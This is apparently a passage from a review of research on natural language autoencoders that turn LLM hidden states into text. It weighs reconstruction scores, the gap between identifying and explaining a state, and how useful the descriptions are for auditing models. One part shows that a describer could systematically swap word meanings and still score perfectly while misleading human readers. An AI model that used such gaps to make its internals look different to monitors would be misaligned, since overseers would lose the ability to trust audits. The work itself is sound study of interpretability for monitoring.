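Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on Qwen3-8B help to explain why a description can reconstruct a hidden state well without capturing the model's reasoning. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. Much of a hidden state evidently reflects the most recent words, so a describer can score well by repeating them. The researchers also had the model answer mathematics problems immediately and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. The descriptions did so more often after the first 100 rounds of training, then less often as training went on, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions may lose details that help little with reconstruction as they gain details that help more.

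### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the description is a correct explanation. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and also interprets the state as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state. If so, deleting the interpretation would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector.

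They give a second example in which both descriptions are true. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas forms an internal representation of Texas before it answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from the question to its answer.

This argument is about what the score can establish, and it doesn't measure how often explanations are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that those claims were about the source text and that nobody had tested claims about what the model was doing. They accept that changing "reward" to "penalty" affected the model's behaviour, but they think this shows only that the words identify a state with some influence on the choice,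 not that the state is a belief about rewards. They propose editing the explanatory part of a description, steering the model with the difference, and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

The criticism matters most to people who use descriptions to audit a model. If the question is only whether a description preserves a detail, identification may be enough. A description that contains the figure 33 preserves the number of payable crates even if it wrongly explains where 33 came from.

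Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions. Suppose the describer swapped the words "damaged" and "intact" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the state. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person would read the opposite of the truth. In practice, the describers seem to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly.

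Denamganaï also measured how much readers learn from the descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two details changed. Other models had to rank the true account first. The score runs from 0%, for a reader given evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, for a perfect ranking. A judge model that read the conversation scored 92% to 100%. With only the description, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Readers did much better when the false accounts came from different conversations, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore kept enough to recognise a conversation but lost most of the details that separated a true account from a close imitation.

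One of Denamganaï's tests comes closest to showing that a describer leaves out something a hidden state contains. A simple classifier could tell from the hidden state whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B, and the results stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training. They suspect that hidden states may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's classifier results suggest that hidden states do hold some of this information, at least in the two models tested.

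### Facts a model reports less well from the text

The descriptions were more useful than the original text for inferring facts about the author or period. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts by authors of different ages, excerpts from books written between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. They removed any document that revealed the answer, then asked Qwen3-8B for the author's age group, the period or the native language, once with the document and once with only descriptions of its own hidden states. They worded each question in 32 ways, and the model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

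The hidden states come from the text, so they can't contain more information about the author than the text does. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the descriptions increased the usable information. The clues to a writer's native language are small peculiarities of grammar scattered through an essay, and a description can simply name the language. A stronger model needs less of this help. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text.

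Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has latent knowledge of these attributes, meaning knowledge it doesn't report when asked. This may be right, since guessing an author's background helps to predict the next word. But Qwen read eight descriptions for each of four to eight places in the document, and each description took extra computation. The describer was also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, and may have learned from them which features of an author are worth mentioning. Training the same describer to write from the text instead of the hidden states, then comparing the two sets of descriptions, would show how much the hidden states contribute.

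If the conclusion holds, a model's hidden states can contain a detail that is easy to put into words, and the model can still leave it out of its writing when asked for it directly. The subtraction in the table task may be a similar case.

### A description is not a trace

Neither kind of experiment directly measures what ordinary written reasoning loses. A describer writes hundreds of tokens about one hidden state, whereas a model writing a trace adds a single token at each position. The describer is trained to cover as much of that state as it can. The model writing a trace is usually trained to give a good answer, and it can leave out anything it can recompute or look up. As Denamganaï points out, a description also comes from a separate model afterward and never affects what the first model does, while a trace becomes part of the model's own input.

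A gap in a description therefore doesn't mean the model has lost that information. If a description of the soup problem omits the price, the reconstructor can't recover it, but the model solving the problem can still read "24¢" in the question. A good description also doesn't show that the model would have written the same thing itself or could have used it.

A more direct test would be to replace a model's hidden state with one rebuilt from a description and check whether the answer stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 plans to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description of the model's hidden state to be about a mouse, then rebuilt one state from the original description and another from the edited one. Adding the difference between the two to the model's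 state changed the rhyme about half the time. When they instead replaced the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, while the older Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the line with "mouse". The plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several positions or layers, in which case a description of one state can't capture all of it.

The table task from Ryd and colleagues would suit this kind of test because the two numbers and their difference are known in advance. The describer would have to work on a model retrained for the task, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues found is often possible when the retraining is light. The FVE rose by 0.08 to 0.12 for retrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for versions of Llama 3.3 70B on prompts related to their secret word. If the rebuilt states still led to the right colour, the descriptions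 would have kept the information needed for the answer, whatever their FVE.
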